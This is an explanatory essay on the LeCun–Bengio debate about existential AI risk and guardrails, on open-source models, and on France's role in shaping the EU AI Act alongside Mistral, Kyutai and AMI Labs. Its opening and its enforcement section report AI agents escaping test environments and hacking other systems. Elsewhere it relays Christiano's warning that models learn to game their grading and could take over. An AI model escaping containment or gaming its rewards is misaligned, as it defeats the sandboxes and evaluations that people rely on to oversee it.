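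Reuters reported in December 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. This does not show that the agents wanted power, and no existential catastrophe has followed. But LeCun's plan relies on a sandbox to contain a system while people find out whether it is safe, and he had expected developers to manage that with systems well below human intelligence.

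### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun proposes what he calls objective-driven AI. A person gives the system an objective, and it searches for a series of actions that will achieve it. Guardrails built into the search limit what it may choose, so the system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails". He argued that a prompt is much weaker because an LLM's response to it depends entirely on how the model was trained. In June 2023 he told Griffiths, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried," moments after saying that nobody had built it yet and that he did not know whether it would work.

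Bengio objected that people find it very hard to tell a machine what they really intend. What they write down will not quite match what they want, and a powerful system can amplify the difference. He said that economics and more than a decade of AI research supported this. LeCun's design would make a system obey its guardrails, but guardrails have the same problem as objectives, because somebody has to say what counts as harm in situations nobody has thought of.

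LeCun thought it very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligent system would fail to give it good objectives, but building such a system and giving it good objectives are different skills. In the exchange with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz transcribed, LeCun said that corporations are also more capable than any one person and that the law keeps them under control. Readers replied that the law has not controlled them very well, and gave the example of Shell concealing what it knew about climate change.

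By 2025 LeCun conceded that setting the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though he did not think it was infeasible. He nevertheless considered an AI system about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as the next jetliner you board is to blow up. Nobody can know the risk for a machine that does not exist, whereas airlines know theirs from millions of flights.

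Bengio made a similar point to reporters in November 2023. "He doesn't know — nobody knows," he said in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), and he thought it dangerous to rule out catastrophe without strong evidence. LeCun thought the burden of proof lay with the other side. He wrote that month that there was not "a shred of evidence" that AI changed the nature of safety, and he mocked the idea that society should reject a technology because somebody doesn't fully understand it. He welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute, hoping it would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations". Bengio later chaired an international scientific report on the subject, with a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, as he recounts in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

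### Whether open source is a separate question

LeCun had been accusing AI companies of regulatory capture. On 29 October 2023 Tegmark publicly told LeCun that he would "love to hear you make arguments rather than acronyms". According to one of LeCun's posts on Hugging Face, Tegmark also said that existential risk had nothing to do with open source.

Tegmark was right that answering one question does not settle the other. Whether a machine will seek power does not depend on who can download it. Someone can take the risk of extinction seriously and also fear a few companies controlling AI. Bengio does, and told Business Insider that concentration of power was "the number two problem". Hinton cited his departure from Google as evidence that the fear of extinction was not a corporate plot, since he had left to speak freely about it.

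LeCun's case for releasing all but a few models depends on his view of the risk. If the danger is as unlikely as an asteroid strike, the benefits of openness easily outweigh it. If the risk is several per cent, the most capable models need a separate decision, because nobody can take back a release. In an October 2023 Facebook argument that drew more than 150 comments, Bengio compared open-sourcing powerful systems to handing out dangerous weapons. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash* reports LeCun's reply that AI's purpose is to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm, but that purpose does little to prevent misuse once somebody else has the model.

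Openness also weakens some of LeCun's reasons for not worrying. If thousands of people have copies of a system, each copy has to be turned off separately, and some of those people may not want to do it. They may also remove the system's guardrails, as they already can with open models. LeCun replied, as he does about cyberattacks, that defenders outnumber attackers, and added that the defenders would have more powerful AI. That could work against criminals, but it would not help if the defenders could not control their own systems either. Preventing that depends on his technical solution working.

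### Positions in late 2026

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the lectures in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). Christiano's worry, a version of Bengio's about objectives, is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

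LeCun had, if anything, become more dismissive. At VivaTech that June he said there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through LLMs, and called belief in such a path "a bit of a delusion". He again called it arrogant to think that only a few people could control AI. He also mocked Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center", saying there would be no such thing the following year. On security disasters, he said email had brought spam and scams, and people had fixed those too. People can correct harms like spam as they go along, but Christiano and Hinton are worried about one that would leave nobody able to correct it.

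Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a position between the two in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Three years earlier, LeCun had recommended an article by Kapoor and Narayanan that argued against fears of extinction. The three co-authors still think that how fast AI changes society will depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities. But they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, without assuming that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is close to the exception LeCun made for mathematics and code.

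Kapoor and his co-authors mainly propose making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. In 2023 Mitchell had cited society's resilience as a reason not to fear extinction, but Kapoor and his co-authors think much of that resilience has yet to be built.

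## Mistral, Niel's investments and the dispute over the AI Act

LeCun wanted governments to regulate AI products but not research. In November 2023 the French government was asking for something similar in Brussels, where negotiators were finishing the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. They disagreed over whether the law should impose duties on companies that make foundation models, or only on companies that turn those models into products. The issue mattered to France because Mistral, a new company in Paris, made foundation models.

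### How Paris came to have AI companies

Most founders of the new French companies had worked for American ones. Meta's laboratory had been hiring in Paris since 2015, and Google DeepMind also had an office there. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, while Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Lample and Lacroix had worked on the original LLaMA. The three had met as students at the École polytechnique, and they founded Mistral in April 2023.

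That June, before it had a product, Mistral raised €105 million from investors including the American fund Lightspeed, at a valuation of €240 million. On 27 September it released Mistral 7B under a licence that let anyone use the model commercially. The company said the model beat a version of Llama 2 almost twice its size on every benchmark it tried. It also released a version tuned for chat, which it called a demonstration and which had no built-in moderation.

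Paris was beginning to attract outsiders too. Poolside, another AI startup, had American founders who chose the city as their base.

### Niel's stake in the outcome

Berthelot and Patel reported on the day of the conference that Niel and Saadé were seed investors in Mistral and had also put money into Poolside. Schmidt had joined Mistral's seed round too, so all three founders of the non-profit Kyutai had money in the leading French AI company. Niel must have put less into that round than the €100 million his group promised Kyutai, but he could make a profit on his Mistral investment.

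He also owned Scaleway, and rules that discouraged people from training models in France would have driven customers away from it as well as reducing the value of his shares. Saadé also had an interest as a buyer, because his shipping group planned to use AI in its operations, human resources and customer relations. In 2025 the group signed a €100 million partnership with Mistral.

### Rules for uses or rules for models

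The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, based a system's obligations on its intended use. Software for sorting job applications would face stricter rules than a spam filter. The draft did not mention foundation models, which have no single use. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the companies that make them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), negotiators were making progress by the autumn on a tiered version, with stricter requirements for more powerful models.

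Then, at a technical meeting on 10 November, a week before ai-PULSE, France and Germany asked for the whole approach to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German MEP, later said that when he left the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the two governments argued that companies like Mistral would suffer.

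Niel took the same position when he launched Kyutai. "We are more in an innovation stage than a regulation stage," he said, according to Scaleway. He thought Europe was 12 months behind the United States and should innovate first, then regulate "if it's required". He also said that the big AI companies were behind the rules coming in America and that those rules would stifle innovation. LeCun makes the same charge, which he calls regulatory capture. Barrot, the digital minister, promised at the same event to argue that over-regulating AI was a mistake.

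Italy joined France and Germany in a paper that Reuters obtained. They wrote that the AI Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as ...", TechInformed reported. Their plan would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for model makers. Companies would choose whether to sign a code of conduct, which would then bind them, with no sanctions at first. Signatories would publish their models' technical details, intended uses and results from bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines, Agence Europe reported.

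Fourteen AI specialists, including Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), replied in Le Monde on 27 November. In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*, they argued for keeping duties on models, and pointed out that even the developers do not know exactly how these models work. If the law regulated only the products that other companies build on the models, a hospital supplier or carmaker would be responsible for faults it had not caused and could not inspect.

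Bengio and his co-signatories supported Parliament's version. It would make developers manage risks, give their customers full documentation and submit models to independent experts before release and regularly afterwards. The signatories thought a voluntary code was too uncertain to replace these rules. They feared disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents. Their article did not mention extinction, although Bengio had argued about it with LeCun all year. Anyone who agreed with LeCun about existential risk could still accept their argument.

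Negotiators met again on the day the article appeared and made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

### The agreement of December 2023

The Commission broke the deadlock with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the requirements. The final talks began on 6 December and ended in a political agreement late on 8 December. Parliament still had to approve the text, which it did in March 2024, and the Act entered into force that August, although Scaleway wrote in its account of the conference that the Act "became law" with the December agreement.

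Under the agreement, makers of general-purpose models have to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Open models are exempt from some of these requirements. Makers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have stricter duties, including safety tests and reporting of serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, which in 2023 meant the largest models.

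The law does regulate models, so France lost on the principle, but it won a good deal on the details. Macron was still unhappy, and a few days later he said in Toulouse that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

### Whether rules on models hurt newcomers most

A good argument for the French position is that lawyers, documentation and tests cost a company of 20 people nearly as much as they cost Google, which can afford them more easily. IAPP reported that some European startups said the rules would effectively "kill" them. But tiered rules remove much of this problem. Mistral 7B was far below the threshold for the strict duties, while the best-known American models were close to it or above it.

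The argument also leaves out most newcomers. Far more European startups build products on somebody else's model than train their own, and Bengio and his co-signatories were right that the burden of an exemption would have fallen on these companies. They would have had to prove that their products were safe without any right to information about the most important component. The exemption would also have covered OpenAI and Google, which fits poorly with Niel's recent complaint about rules that suited the big American groups.

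The three governments themselves seem to have doubted that exemptions help small companies. An early proposal would have made the code binding only on large, mostly American providers. According to The Decoder, the governments worried that this would reduce trust in smaller European ones. Bengio and his co-signatories made almost the same point, writing that compliance would serve as a label of trust for European models.

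Later events count against the more alarming predictions. On 10 December, two days after the agreement, Mistral announced that it had raised another €385 million at a valuation of more than €2 billion. Investors had negotiated most of that funding before they knew the outcome, but they kept investing at higher valuations afterwards. In July 2025 Mistral agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign. That same month, Mensch and other European executives asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, so he evidently still thought it a burden. Because the agreement was milder than Parliament's version, Mistral's success does not prove that the stricter rules would have been harmless.

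Niel's investments matter because they bear on whose interests he represented, though they do not make him wrong. He had invested in companies that train models and in the computers they train them on. A founder building a medical product on GPT-4 had the opposite interest. Mistral also had unusually good access to the government because its lobbying was led by Cédric O, a former digital minister close to Macron. Fortune (2023) noted that Germany had a similar favourite in Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch. Supporters of regulation could have commercial interests too. Alex Combessie, who exhibited at ai-PULSE and whose company, Giskard, sold testing tools, said easy testing would allow regulation without slowing innovation.

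### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Because of the €15 million alternative, the maximum fine can be a much larger share of a small company's turnover, though the Commission can impose less.

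Small companies have not been the first targets so far. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after their agents escaped from test environments.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It is now enforcing rules on models while many of the rules on uses have yet to apply, which is nearly the reverse of what France wanted in 2023.

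Mistral probably no longer falls below the threshold that once protected it. The company says it trained its current flagship, Mistral Large 4, on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. By a rough calculation, that many chips running at 40% of their peak speed would pass 10²⁵ calculations in about a month. Before publishing the weights, Mistral spent three weeks testing the model with security companies, selected partners and state authorities. That is close to what Bengio and his co-signatories had asked for, and Mistral still released the model on schedule, though it could afford such testing more easily than in 2023.

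### What Mistral became

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly 90 times its seed-round valuation. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. The company's list of participants includes NVIDIA, funds managed by BlackRock, the state of Luxembourg and Hillspire, Schmidt's family office. Niel is not on the list, but he may still hold his original shares.

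*Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one of the co-leaders, the Scaleup Europe Fund, as the European Commission's. EQT, a private firm, manages the fund, but public money that the Commission helped to raise depends on Mistral doing well, and the Commission now enforces the AI Act against Mistral's competitors. In 2023 critics could complain that investors were influencing the rules, and it would be reasonable to watch for the same problem here.

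Mistral released its first flagship, Mistral Large, as a closed model in February 2024 and announced an investment from Microsoft on the same day. Less than three months earlier, the French government had helped to secure lighter rules for open models. The company still keeps some coding and transcription models proprietary, while Mistral Small 4 is free for any use.

Large 4 falls between the two. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), anyone can download, modify and use it, but companies that sell access to hosted models need a separate licence for any commercial use. The licence does not specify how much freedom a product can give its users before it counts as hosting. A European cloud company like Scaleway would need Mistral's permission to offer the model as a service. This policy is more protective than the one Niel chose for Kyutai.

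Mistral's Large 4 is a good open model but well behind the best models. It scored 26 points on a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 32 for the two leading Chinese open models in KIberblick's comparison and 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It compares better with Chinese models at programming. Mistral reports a score of 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code, compared with 19.3% for DeepSeek and 46% for Claude Opus 5.5.

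Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that the training cluster used 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". If so, the result is impressive for the money and supports Mensch's emphasis on efficiency at the first ai-PULSE. But Mistral's models are not the most capable available, and its better selling point is control. Stock said that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for continuity, because they fear losing access to a closed model, as happened when Washington cut off Anthropic's newest ones in June 2026. Niel's 2023 argument that Europe needed its own AI sounded mostly patriotic at the time, but it now gives customers a reason to buy from Mistral.

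### Kyutai and AMI Labs

Kyutai stayed small and concentrated on speech. In July 2024 it presented Moshi, a voice model that listens and talks at the same time, so users can interrupt it as they would a person. Moshi processes sound directly. Most voice assistants at the time converted speech to text, passed the text to an LLM and read out the answer, which caused delays and lost the speaker's tone. Kyutai said eight people had built Moshi in six months. In September 2024 Kyutai published the weights, code and a detailed technical report, as it had promised when it launched.

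In December 2025, three of Kyutai's six founding researchers, Zeghidour, Défossez and Mazaré, launched a company called Gradium with $70 million in seed funding. Niel and Schmidt were among the investors. Everyone is still free to use Moshi, which Kyutai released openly. But Niel had said that the laboratory had "no business objective", and two years later some of its founders and backers had a business based on its expertise. This was arguably a success for French AI, since the researchers did not have to join Google to make money from their work.

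LeCun made a bigger return in late 2025, when he quit Meta to start AMI Labs in Paris and build world models (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). He is executive chairman, and the chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who also runs Nabla, a French company that makes AI software for doctors. Pascale Fung, who had shared a stage with LeCun in Hong Kong in 2023, leads research and innovation.

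In March 2026 AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, then the largest seed round for a European startup and more than eight times the size of Mistral's. The company did not expect to sell anything for about five years. Jeff Bezos's investment firm co-led the round, and NVIDIA and Samsung also invested.

The hopes of 2023 have partly come true. Paris can now keep researchers who once had to work for American laboratories, and it has attracted LeCun back from Meta's top scientific job. Money is less of an obstacle than Niel feared, but much of it comes from America and Korea. Other French founders have turned to American buyers. Datadog bought Adaptive ML in June 2026, and Hugging Face, an American company started by three Frenchmen, agreed in August to be taken over by NVIDIA.

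Barrot told the first ai-PULSE that France had not lost this battle. Mistral, its LLM company, is respectable but trails both the Americans and the Chinese. France's chance of leading depends more on LeCun being right that LLMs are a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he repeated this claim at a conference in July. If he is wrong, AMI Labs will have spent a billion dollars on the less useful technology, and Mistral will still need far more computing power to catch up.
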